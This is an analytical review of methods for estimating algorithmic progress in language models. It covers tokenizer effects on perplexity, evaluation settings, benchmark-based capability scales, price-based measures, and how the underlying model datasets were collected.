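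Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argue for routinely summing the probability over tokenisations. They found that this improved perplexity per word by up to 1.9% on English arXiv abstracts. By the 1/20 rule, the 0.45% reduction in loss on Wikipedia is equivalent to about 9% more compute. That is negligible compared with the other errors in a historical series, so researchers estimating algorithmic progress can ignore it.

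### Whether bits per byte favours some tokenizers

Bits per byte is not strictly independent of the tokenizer, although many researchers describe it that way. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this using untrained models. An untrained model spreads its probability evenly over its V possible tokens, so its loss per token is log₂(V) bits. Its bits per byte is that loss times the number of tokens per byte. A larger vocabulary raises the loss per token and lowers the number of tokens per byte, but the two changes don't cancel. On English web text, with a standard method of building word pieces, bits per byte was lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000.

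The differences can be large. Untrained models using two published tokenizers, each with a vocabulary of 200,000, differed by 0.88 bits per byte. One of the tokenizers allows tokens to run across word boundaries, so it cuts the text into fewer pieces. A tokenizer that cuts text into blocks of equal length always gives an untrained model exactly 8 bits per byte. Ordinary tokenizers give lower values because developers build them from real text, making frequent strings single tokens, so they reflect some of the language's patterns before the network is trained.

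Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no measure can have all three of the following properties:

- Only the true distribution of the text gets the best expected score.
- Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score.
- Untrained models get the same score under every tokenizer.

Bits per byte has the first two properties, which seem to be the right ones to keep for measuring algorithmic progress. A tokenizer is part of the method, and if a better one lets developers predict text equally well with less compute, that is algorithmic progress. Subtracting each tokenizer's advantage would remove a real gain. The result matters more to someone who wants to know how much of the gain came from the network alone.

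Unigram-normalized loss does subtract a starting point, the loss of a simple baseline based only on how frequent each token is. Tao and colleagues (2024) supported it by reporting a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo traced this correlation to differences in model size, since larger models do better on both measures. After they removed each size's average, the correlation was 0.057. The two measures also favoured different vocabularies at every model size. A dataset that covers many model sizes can therefore make two measures look interchangeable even when they rank tokenizers differently.

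Lower bits per byte also doesn't guarantee a more capable model. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents with different tokenizers. The correlation between bits per byte and task scores was 0.02 on a grammar test and −0.30 on a set of mathematics problems, where −1 would be perfect agreement. But the task scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as between repeated runs, which would weaken any correlation. The models were also similar in size. The finding is a reason to distrust small differences in bits per byte between models with different tokenizers, but it matters less for models whose compute differs by orders of magnitude.

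### Which units the historical dataset uses

Ho and colleagues describe the scores in their dataset as token-level perplexities. For word-level models, this is the same as perplexity per word. It is unclear whether the scores for word-piece models are also per word. Those scores come partly from papers and partly from the team's own evaluations of 25 models.

For those 25, the team used the evaluation software that Biderman and colleagues describe. According to its documentation, *A framework for evaluating autoregressive language models*, the WikiText task outputs perplexity per word, perplexity per byte and bits per byte, but not perplexity per token. The 25 scores are therefore probably per word, which would make them comparable with the older results. The team does not state in the paper which output it recorded, so confirming this would require checking the scores in the public dataset.

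Scores copied from papers are a bigger risk, because some authors may have reported perplexity per word piece. Probably only a minority did, since histograms in both versions of the paper show that most models tested on a given corpus have vocabularies of about the same size. On WikiText-103, that is the size of the corpus's own word list.

### The vocabulary-size check

Ho and colleagues tested whether tokenizers affect their result by adding a term to the preferred equation:

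L = (A/N^a)·e^(−p·t) + (B/D^b)·e^(−q·t) + γ·ln(V)

Here V is the vocabulary size and γ is a fitted constant. In the preprint, the doubling time fell from 8.4 to 8.0 months, with a 95% interval of 4.0 to 17.1. In the published version, it fell from 6.1 to 5.5 months, with a 90% interval of 2.6 to 11.8. The extra term did not noticeably improve predictions in either version. Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that differences in tokenization do not substantially change their results.

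The check is weak because most models tested on the same text have the same vocabulary size. For these models, γ·ln(V) is a constant for each text, and the equation already includes such constants, A and B. Only the few models with unusual vocabularies provide evidence of the tokenizer's effect, and they also differ from the rest in other ways.

For typical models the new term works much like an irreducible loss for each corpus. In the published version, adding an actual irreducible loss gave a doubling time of 5.4 months, almost the same as the 5.5 from the vocabulary term. (The preprint's figures are further apart, at 8.8 and 8.0 months.)

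The term also has the wrong form. Changing the tokenizer changes the number of tokens per word, which multiplies the loss per token by some factor, whereas γ·ln(V) adds a fixed amount. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 and 1.3 tokens per word is tested on WikiText-103. If its loss per word is 3.23, its loss per token is 0.75 lower, and γ would have to be 0.44 to offset the difference from a word-level model. If its loss per word is 4, the gap is 0.92 and γ would have to be 0.55, so no single value works for both. The term is also the same for any two tokenizers with equally large vocabularies, even though one may produce many more tokens, as in Schaeffer and Koyejo's example with 200,000 entries.

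Ho and colleagues could easily test this directly by refitting the equation after converting every word-piece score to perplexity per word, or after leaving out the models whose unit they can't establish. Until someone does this, the check mainly shows that the estimate is stable when each corpus gets another constant.

### How much a switch to word pieces could matter

Ho and colleagues mention one direct measurement of the effect, in which replacing words with word pieces in an LSTM lowered perplexity by about 30% with the architecture otherwise unchanged. They expect such switches to appear in their data as a single jump around the time of the first GPT model in 2018, which could exaggerate progress.

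A 30% reduction from a perplexity of 20 lowers the loss from 3.00 to 2.64. By the 1/20 rule, this is equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of (3.00/2.64)^20, or about 13. But LSTMs of that period usually had higher perplexities, and the same reduction from 60 is equivalent to only about 6 times the compute. The exponents from the preprint's fit, which imply k = 0.025, would square both factors, giving about 160 and 38.

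Ho and colleagues don't specify whether the new score is per word or per word piece, so it isn't clear how much of the 30% reduction is an artefact. If the new score is per word piece, a tokenizer that produces only 1.10 to 1.14 tokens per word would be enough to cause the whole reduction, with no improvement in the predictions. If both scores are per word, the reduction is real and belongs in the estimate.

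Suppose the whole effect were an artefact and applied to every recent model but to no early one. A 13-fold error spread evenly over nine years would turn a true rate of 2.3 times a year into a measured rate of 3.0. A fitted trend line can exaggerate a sudden jump further. If the models are spread evenly over the period and the jump comes in the middle, it raises the line's slope by one and a half times the average yearly effect, and the true rate would be only about 2.0. This scenario is close to a worst case, since most models in the dataset seem to use the corpus's own word list.

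The tokenizer also affects the other quantities in the equation. Word pieces increase the token count of the training data, but because the fitted exponent b is small, 30% more tokens changes the data term by less than 1%. The effect on parameters can be larger. If a model stores 1,024 numbers for each vocabulary entry, the WikiText-103 word list requires 274 million parameters, while a vocabulary of 50,000 requires 51 million. Developers can reduce the difference by storing fewer numbers for rare words. If they don't, switching to word pieces makes a model appear to use parameters more efficiently, and some of that improvement is real.

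### Undoing WikiText's formatting

Salesforce distributes WikiText as files that need no further processing, with the text already split into word-level tokens. This suits a model trained on the same files, but a web-trained model has rarely seen text with spaces around the punctuation. GPT-2's developers restored more ordinary formatting before testing. According to Ho and colleagues, this improved perplexity on WikiText-103 by about 10%. By the 1/20 rule, that is equivalent to using roughly twice the compute.

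Whether this distorts the comparison depends on the rest of the dataset. Testing a web-trained model on the original files puts it at a disadvantage that has little to do with how well it predicts English, and restoring the formatting removes that disadvantage. Inconsistent testing is the greater danger, because if the first web-trained models were tested on the original files and later ones on restored text, the change would look like progress. Ho and colleagues expect differences in formatting to act mostly as noise, but acknowledge that the differences could inflate the estimate if practice improved over time.

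### Stride and context length

A model's context length is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. Many models can't fit a whole WikiText test article within that limit, so they process it in several windows. Biderman and colleagues describe the simplest method, which is to cut the text into windows that don't overlap. With a context length of 2,048, a text of 4,500 tokens needs three windows. The first tokens in each window are hard to predict because the model has no access to the text before that window.

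Overlapping windows reduce this problem. The evaluator moves the window forward by a fixed number of tokens, called the stride, and scores only the new ones. With a context length of 1,024, the model predicts each token from an average of about 512 earlier tokens if the windows don't overlap, 768 with a stride of 512, and 992 with a stride of 64. But a stride of 64 takes up to 16 times as much computation as non-overlapping windows.

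Ho and colleagues write that evaluators of larger models adopted longer strides to save computation. Citing Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, they estimate that this raises perplexity by around 10% at realistic settings. This makes newer models look worse and understates progress by about a factor of 2 in compute for each affected model. The team's own 25 evaluations probably have the same problem, since the software they used doesn't overlap its windows. Longer context lengths partly offset the effect because fewer tokens fall near the start of a window.

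Context length probably matters more than any other test setting. Ho and colleagues combined published results on how context length affects loss with data on how context lengths grew. They estimated that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts is 10% to 60% of the reduction from algorithmic progress. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they did not control for context length in their main fit.

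If that reduction is part of the measured progress, removing it would lengthen the published doubling time from 6.1 months to between 6.8 and 15 months and lower the yearly factor from 3.9 to between 3.4 and 1.7. Adjustments in the upper half of that range would change the result more than most of the paper's robustness checks do.

It is debatable whether to remove the effect of context length. Ho and colleagues consider the ability to handle long texts to be largely a result of algorithmic progress, and researchers had to develop new methods to reduce the compute that long contexts require. But an evaluator can also raise or lower a model's score just by changing how much text the model sees. The best solution would be to report two estimates, one with every model at its full context length and one with the same limit for all, such as 512 tokens. The second would measure progress on short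 passages.

The high end of the 10% to 60% range is unlikely to apply to the most recent models, because WikiText's test articles average only about 4,100 tokens. Context beyond that length hardly affects the scores unless the evaluator joins unrelated articles.

### Adaptation during the test

Some systems adapt to the test text during evaluation, either by using a cache to raise the probability of words that have appeared recently or by continuing to update the model's parameters. Both methods lower perplexity because articles repeat names and technical terms, and neither adds to the training compute recorded in the dataset.

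The results listed on Salesforce's page show how large the effect can be. Grave and colleagues (2016) tested the same kind of LSTM with and without a cache:

| | WikiText-2 perplexity | WikiText-103 perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99.3 | 48.7 |
| With a cache of 100 words | 81.6 | 44.8 |
| With a cache of 2,000 words | 68.9 | 40.8 |

By the 1/20 rule, the larger cache improves results as much as using about 5 times the compute on WikiText-2 and 2.5 times on WikiText-103. Ho and colleagues exclude models with caches or retrieval systems, which removes the clearest cases, but they still list adaptation during the test as a remaining source of variation, with effects sometimes as large as the 10% from formatting.

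The direction of any bias is uncertain because these methods were already in use by 2016 and may have improved the scores of early models as much as those of later ones. A dataset should record whether each score includes adaptation and use the unadapted score where a paper gives both.

### Noise and drift

Differences in test settings bias the estimated rate only if they are correlated with release date. If some models have a 10% advantage and others a 10% disadvantage, regardless of when they came out, the errors widen the interval around the estimate but don't consistently push the estimate up or down. The preferred model's mean squared error in the published cross-validation is 0.0468, so a typical prediction is off by about 0.22 in loss, or 24% in perplexity. Independent errors of 10% would account for only about a quarter of that variance.

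Drift, a change in common practice over the years, is more serious. The table below gives the approximate size of each effect and what it would do if it became more common. The compute factors use the 1/20 rule.

| Change | Effect on the score | Equivalent compute | Effect on measured progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting per word piece, at 1.3 pieces per word | Loss 23% lower | 190 times | Exaggerates |
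| Switching one LSTM to word pieces | Perplexity 30% lower | 6 to 13 times | Exaggerates, if an artefact |
| Undoing WikiText's formatting | Perplexity 10% lower | 2 times | Exaggerates, if only later models benefit |
| Using a longer stride | Perplexity up to 10% higher | 2 times | Hides |
| Adding a large cache | Perplexity 16% to 31% lower | 2.5 to 5 times | Exaggerates |
| Using longer contexts | 10% to 60% of the yearly gain | Varies | Exaggerates, unless counted as progress |

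Ho and colleagues reply that drift in evaluation can't explain their result. Their estimates imply that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%, which they consider much more than such drift could plausibly produce in a year.

This is a good argument against all the measured progress being an artefact. Reductions of 10% a year compound to a fall of almost 70% over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023. For artefacts alone to produce that fall, evaluators would have had to find a new advantage each year as large as the one from undoing WikiText's formatting, and there aren't enough known effects of that size.

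The argument is less convincing as a defence of the exact rate, because the 10% comes from the same fit and so already includes any drift. Drift also doesn't have to continue every year to matter. A single 30% reduction from word pieces equals more than three years of progress at that rate.

As a rough worst case, suppose that word pieces lowered the perplexity of all recent models by 30%, formatting and adaptation each lowered it by 10%, longer strides raised it by 10%, and none of these effects applied to early models. Together they would account for about 40% of the total fall in log perplexity, even without any contribution from context length. The published doubling time would then lengthen from 6.1 to about 10 months. If only a quarter of recent models were affected, it would lengthen to about 6.8 months, well within the reported uncertainty. The second case seems more realistic because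 many models use the corpora's own vocabularies.

A sudden change in practice might also show up as a temporary acceleration. In the published version, Ho and colleagues allowed the rate of progress to differ before and after a cutoff year, and tried each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for the 2017 cutoff. This fits a jump in 2018 from the switch to word pieces. But the transformer appeared in 2017, so a real improvement could produce the same pattern. Ho and colleagues also caution that the test has little statistical power.

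To separate these explanations, researchers would need to record the unit, formatting, stride, context length and any adaptation for each score, then check whether the mix changes with release date. Retesting models under common settings is better where their weights are available. Ho and colleagues evaluated only 25 models themselves, and they note that papers often gave too little detail to verify how the other scores were produced.

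## Using task benchmarks instead of perplexity

Most recent estimates of algorithmic progress measure capability by performance on tasks, such as answering exam questions or fixing software bugs. One reason is that the developers of leading closed models rarely publish perplexities or the token probabilities needed to calculate them. Another is that developers put more and more effort into post-training, which follows the initial training on text prediction (pre-training) and teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. Post-training can make a model much more useful without improving its predictions of Wikipedia articles. Task scores reflect that gain and are closer to what users care about. They can also be compared between models that split text into tokens differently, because the split doesn't affect whether an answer is right.

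### Saturation

The main drawback of task benchmarks is that they saturate, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them. According to Epoch AI, this tends to happen within one to three years. In a comparison of the GPT models, Epoch AI notes that most benchmarks on which GPT-3 got a meaningful score in 2020 had saturated before GPT-5 came out in 2025. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 93% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 16,000 questions. Newer benchmarks have the opposite problem of being too hard to distinguish older models. GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

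A benchmark loses precision well before scores reach 100%. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a toy model of the hardest FrontierMath problems. In it, a score of 50% determines a language model's capability to within 0.75 points on Epoch AI's capability index, but a score of 95% only to within 4 points. The curve that relates capability to score flattens near the top, so the same error in the score corresponds to a wider range of capabilities. Researchers therefore have to combine several benchmarks into one scale to follow progress over many years.

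### Joining benchmarks into one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, does this with a single equation:

score = σ(α·(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. With a steeper slope, scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a narrower range of capability.

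Researchers know only the scores, and have to work out C, D and α from models that took more than one benchmark. Here is a simplified example with invented scores:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| B | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| C | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| D | not tested | 73% | 3 |

Suppose the easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and slope 1. We can then calculate the capabilities of models A, B and C from their scores on it. Model C scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty equals model C's capability, which is 2. Model B scores 27% on the hard benchmark, which implies a slope of 1. We can now estimate model D's capability as 3, even though models A and D were never tested on the same benchmark.

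The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. The team fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

The full dataset contains 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Because the scale depends on overlap in the benchmarks used to test different models, the team dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. Among models that set a new capability record at release, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

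The equation lets scores fall to zero, but guessing on a four-option test still gets 25%, so the fit assigns some capability to a model that is only guessing. The equation also reduces each model to a single number, so it can't capture differences in what models are good at. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on the image benchmark. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an outside extension, uses four numbers per model for a similar reason. Most humans do very well on abstract puzzles and close to chance on expert science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, and one number can't represent both.

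When a model had several scores on the same benchmark under different test settings, the team used the highest. This probably favours models that people have tested more often.

### From capability to a yearly rate

The next step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k·ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute with unchanged methods, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the team used families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Only three families had enough data, all generations of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so doubling the compute raises capability by about 0.12 units.

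With k fixed, each model's b is its capability minus k·ln(F). Among record-setting models, excluding those trained by distillation (in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one), b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same gain from compute alone would require multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This factor is the central estimate of algorithmic progress.

The estimate depends heavily on k. It is 4 times a year with k from LLaMA 2, 5 times with k from LLaMA and 20 times with k from LLaMA 3.1. The 95% intervals together run from 1 to 50 times, though Epoch AI's explainer gives the range as 2 to 50.

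Rearranging the equation shows where this sensitivity comes from. If record capability rises by s a year while compute grows by a factor of G, the yearly efficiency factor is e^(s/k)/G. The central figures imply that G is about 4.5, which fits Epoch AI's estimate that pre-training compute grows 4 to 5 times a year. With s = 0.55, lowering k from 0.20 to 0.12 raises the efficiency factor from 3.5 to about 22. The whole spread therefore comes from differences in how much capability a few Llama models gained from extra compute. The team is suspicious of the low k from LLaMA 3.1 but found no strong reason to exclude it.

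### Other ways of reading the same data

The team also estimated k from all models with known compute, without separating them into families. This gave k = 0.22 and progress of 2.7 times a year (95% interval 1.1 to 6.5). Newer models tend to have both better methods and more compute, so this approach attributes some of the gain from methods to compute and underestimates the rate of progress.

Adding the release date to the regression gave an estimate of 20 times a year (7 to 40), which implies a k of about 0.12. This regression has to separate the effects of time and compute, which rise together in the data, so a small change in the data could shift much of the gain from one to the other. Neither regression is clearly better than the family method, but including the date changes the estimate by a factor of about 7.

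A third method avoids the equation. The team took a band of capability 0.3 units wide, found the first model in it, then tracked later models in the band that used less compute than any before them. Across ten overlapping bands, the compute used fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of 10. Each band's trend line is based on few models, and a short gap between releases can produce absurd rates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute, which implies a 5¹²-fold reduction per year.

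The width of the bands is also a problem. At k = 0.168, a difference of 0.3 units corresponds to a factor of 6 in compute, or a year of progress at the central rate. A later model at the bottom of a band can look more efficient than an earlier one at the top just because it is less capable, which would tend to inflate the estimates.

The estimated rate of progress also depends on the choice of models. It is about 5× per year with distilled models included and about 9× per year when the trend follows the models with the best methods at each date. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by measuring capability on a different index and tracking the least compute used to reach each level.

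### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b on MMLU

A simpler approach compares two models on one benchmark. Epoch AI's explainer compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU. The explainer uses the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores in non-reasoning GPT models to estimate how much more compute GPT-3 would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The estimate implies algorithmic progress by a factor of 2 to 5 a year, or roughly 40 to 4,000 over the five years.

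The premise that gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 used equal training compute seems right. OpenAI reports that the larger gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and that gpt-oss-20b took almost 10 times fewer. At 40% of the chip's peak speed, 210,000 hours would give about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the usual estimate of 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3.

The conversion from scores to compute is less reliable. The GPT models used for it also improved their methods from one generation to the next, which makes compute look more effective than it was and algorithmic progress look slower. Other differences make progress look faster. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b on text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, which suits MMLU. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal et al., 2025) describes it as a reasoning model, one that works through a problem in writing before answering, and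 reports that its training included large-scale distillation. The compute used to train the larger model it learned from isn't counted in its total.

### Progress measured by price

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls. For each model, it multiplies the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token. It then fits the logarithm of this cost as a function of the model's score and the date, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The main sample contains only models that no earlier model beat on both score and price.

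The cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, it fell by an estimated factor of 4.7 a year, but the 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may not have fallen.

Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to isolate algorithmic progress. Anyone can run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. Their prices fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on the mathematics problems. Dividing by the fall in hardware prices gave estimates of algorithmic progress of 3.2 times a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) and 3.3 times a year (1.4 to 7.9), respectively.

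The hardware correction looks slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, so they divide by 1/0.7, or 1.43. But the title of the source they cite refers to a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar, which would mean dividing by 1.3. This would raise the estimates to about 3.5 and 3.6, a small change compared with the intervals.

Restricting the sample to the best-value models affects the estimate much more. With all open-weight models included, the adjusted figure for GPQA Diamond is 0.85, so the cost of a given score rose slightly, although the interval (0.43 to 1.70) includes a modest fall. Gundlach and colleagues note that developers may optimise other models for speed or for abilities outside the benchmark. The figure of 3 times a year therefore describes the cheapest way to get a given score, and a typical open model may have improved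 much less.

It also describes the cost of running a model rather than training it, and the two costs can move in opposite directions. A developer who trains a small model on far more text than usual spends more on training to make each answer cheaper. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) attributes the fall in running costs mainly to distillation, in which small models learn from large ones and improve as the large ones get better. So although this figure is similar to the perplexity-based rate of 3 times a year, the similarity doesn't confirm either one.

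| Estimate | What stays fixed | What falls | Period | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, published version | Perplexity on three texts | Training compute | 2012–2023 | 3.0 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined capability score | Training compute | 2023–2025 | 6 |
| Epoch AI's comparison | MMLU score | Training compute | 2020–2025 | 2 to 5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on one benchmark | Cost of running open models, adjusted for hardware | 2024–2025 | about 3 |

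### Training aimed at the benchmark

Developers can raise a model's score on a task benchmark by training it on similar tasks. This counts as algorithmic progress, since the term covers better data, but it is unclear how far the gain extends to other tasks.

Rosetta Stone tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which a major developer had published a score with benchmarks on which none had. It used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so that the two groups would be similarly difficult. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is equivalent to about twice the compute. If the whole advantage had built up over the three years of data, correcting for it would lower the central estimate from 6 to about 4.7 times a year.

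The difference wasn't statistically significant, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the benchmark used to fix the scale. But the test can detect an advantage only on benchmarks that developers report. Training on exam questions and programming problems in general could raise scores on both groups without helping as much with ordinary work. A trial of six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks, listed in its *Our latest work* in November 2026, gives some reason for caution. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capability index.

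Better data may explain a large part of the measured gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks but cost about 600 times less to train than GPT-2 did seven years earlier. The post's rough breakdown attributes a factor of 8 to better data, a factor of 5 to better learning algorithms, and the rest to cheaper or better-used hardware. By that estimate, data contributed more than half of the compute saving on a logarithmic scale. The post also suggests that better data probably does little for perplexity, which would make rates of progress based on tasks higher than those based on perplexity.

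### Compute that the totals leave out

Distillation and synthetic data (training text written by another model) make a model look efficient partly because the usual totals omit some of the compute behind it. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute. That is a 33-fold improvement, equal to about two years of progress at 6 times a year, but if BERT's training is also counted, DistilBERT took 3% more compute than BERT. The 33-fold figure is right for a developer who already has the larger model, but it doesn't show that a developer could have reached the same capability from scratch with so little compute.

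Leaving out distilled models, as the main Rosetta Stone estimate does, only partly solves the problem. Developers don't always disclose distillation, and many recent models were trained on unknown amounts of synthetic data. Generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of its pre-training compute budget, and that excludes the compute used to train GPT-4o, which produced the data. Epoch AI's compute estimates include pre-training and post-training but exclude synthetic data generation.

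### Reasoning at test time

Reasoning models are another source of gains. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. At its high setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 50%. The additional training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

On the Rosetta Stone scale, o1 scores 0.51 units higher than GPT-4o, equivalent to about 21 times the training compute at k = 0.168. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning techniques reduce the pre-training compute needed by a factor of roughly 10. If a one-off gain of 10 to 21 times fell entirely within the three years of data, it would contribute a factor of 2.2 to 2.8 a year and leave a factor of only about 2 to 3 a year for everything else. This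 is a rough bound, since the trend may not include the full gain.

Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, which isn't counted in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast scores improved with and without holding the cost of running the benchmark fixed. Among the best-value models, holding cost fixed roughly halved the yearly improvement on GPQA Diamond (measured in log-odds) and reduced it by 15% to 20% on the other two benchmarks. Holding cost fixed made no difference for the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, but seven models are too few to be conclusive. A dataset that uses task scores should at least record the reasoning setting and the number of tokens used to get each score.

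### Why a higher rate is not evidence of acceleration

The increase from 3 times a year in Ho and colleagues' work to 6 in the Rosetta Stone estimate doesn't show that progress has sped up, because the two estimates use different tests, periods and models. The perplexity data end in 2023, about when the main Rosetta Stone data begin. They mostly cover research models trained on small corpora, while the Rosetta Stone data consist largely of big commercial and open-weight models. Post-training alone could produce a higher rate on tasks even if pre-training methods improved at a constant pace. The uncertainty ranges also overlap almost completely. To test for acceleration, researchers would need to apply one measure to comparable models from both periods.

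The evidence that capabilities themselves have accelerated is better. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures rose faster once reasoning models arrived, with scores for those models rising two to three times as fast as for others. Epoch AI reports that the top score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 for non-reasoning models. The fourth measure, in which models get only five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and have focused their training.

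Developers also increased compute for post-training and for answering questions, so faster growth in capability doesn't have to come from more efficient training. The Rosetta Stone paper found a similar break in April 2024, after which the yearly gain in capability almost doubled, from 0.35 to 0.69 units. But its method also detected an acceleration an average of 38% of the time in simulations that had none.

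Epoch AI's most recent figure for the efficiency rate is a best guess by Anson Ho, the lead author of both main studies, rather than a new fit to data. In Epoch AI's February 2026 explainer, Ho put the rate at 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This figure includes post-training, which the earlier estimates capture only in part, and Ho thinks progress may have sped up. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which lists its work on the subject up to September 2026, contains no newer yearly rate.

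Epoch AI maintains the capability scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 41 benchmarks by June 2026, and in November it switched to a Bayesian model to get better uncertainty estimates. A change of units alone wouldn't affect the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, because k and the yearly rise in b would change in the same proportion. But if the Bayesian model changes the spacing between weak and strong language models, researchers will have to estimate k and the yearly rise in b again.

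## Collecting the models and handling missing information

Whichever test researchers choose, they can only use models with a published score, date, size and amount of training data. They then deliberately exclude some of these models. Ho and colleagues collected about 410 models and fitted their equation to 231, so either step could easily affect the estimate.

### From 410 models to 231

Ho and colleagues searched for papers that report perplexity on Penn Treebank or WikiText. They describe the resulting sample in several places, and the counts don't all agree:

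| | Main text | Appendices |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | around 200 | 226 |
| Models with a perplexity score | over 400 | around 410 |
| Models that also have a date, parameter count and dataset size | around 231 | 370 |
| Models removed by a limit of three per paper | about 50 | about 35 |

The first two rows differ only by rounding, but the figures in the third row conflict. Most likely, 370 models had the basic facts and 231 remained after the deliberate exclusions. A breakdown by architecture supports this, since it lists 103 transformers and 127 other models "after preprocessing", or 230 in total. If so, missing facts removed about 40 models, the limit of three per paper removed 35 to 50, and the other exclusions removed roughly 90 to 105.

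The main text could also mean that the limit removed 50 of the 231 models and left about 180, but that is hard to reconcile with the breakdown by architecture. Running the public code should show which reading is correct.

If the first reading is right, deliberate choices removed more than three times as many models as missing information did. But the 40 include only models with a published score on these texts, so untested models were never counted.

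### Choosing among a paper's models

If a paper presents a single model, Ho and colleagues record it. If it presents several, they record those that meet at least one of these conditions:

- The developers trained or tested the model on a different benchmark.
- The model has a drastically different number of parameters.
- The model uses significantly different methods from the others in the paper.

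When a paper has ten or more models, the team leaves some out, giving priority to those with the lowest perplexity in each category. They also skip minor variations and ablations that don't change the parameter count. The main fit then uses at most three models per paper, though the team doesn't explain its choice of the three in either passage about this limit.

Models of different sizes from one paper are especially useful because they usually share a date, a training set and most of their methods. Differences between their scores therefore mainly reflect the number of parameters, whose effect the exponent a is supposed to capture. The limit of three models per paper discards some of this information. It removed 11 of the 14 models in the initial dataset from the paper on OPT, a family of openly available models from Meta. Those 11 were between a fifth and a third of all the models the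 limit removed.

Excluding ablations probably makes measured progress faster. An ablation is a version of a model with one component removed to see what that component contributes. Excluding ablations is reasonable because they have recent dates but deliberately worse methods, so including them would make the field look less advanced than it was. The preference for low perplexity could also make progress look faster if later papers tend to test more models, because the best of 20 results will usually beat the best of two.

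### Models left out on purpose

Ho and colleagues exclude five kinds of models:

- **Retrieval:** the model looks up passages in a stored text collection, which doesn't count towards its parameters.
- **Compression or pruning:** the developer shrinks the model after training, so its final size understates what the training took.
- **Neural architecture search:** a program tries out many network designs, and the usual compute total omits the search.
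- **Distillation:** the usual total omits the training of the larger teacher model.
- **Caches:** the model adapts to the test text during the evaluation.

The stated reason is that these models probably scale differently from the rest, particularly in their optimal ratio of parameters to data. Another reason is that all five techniques can produce a better score than the recorded parameters and data would suggest.

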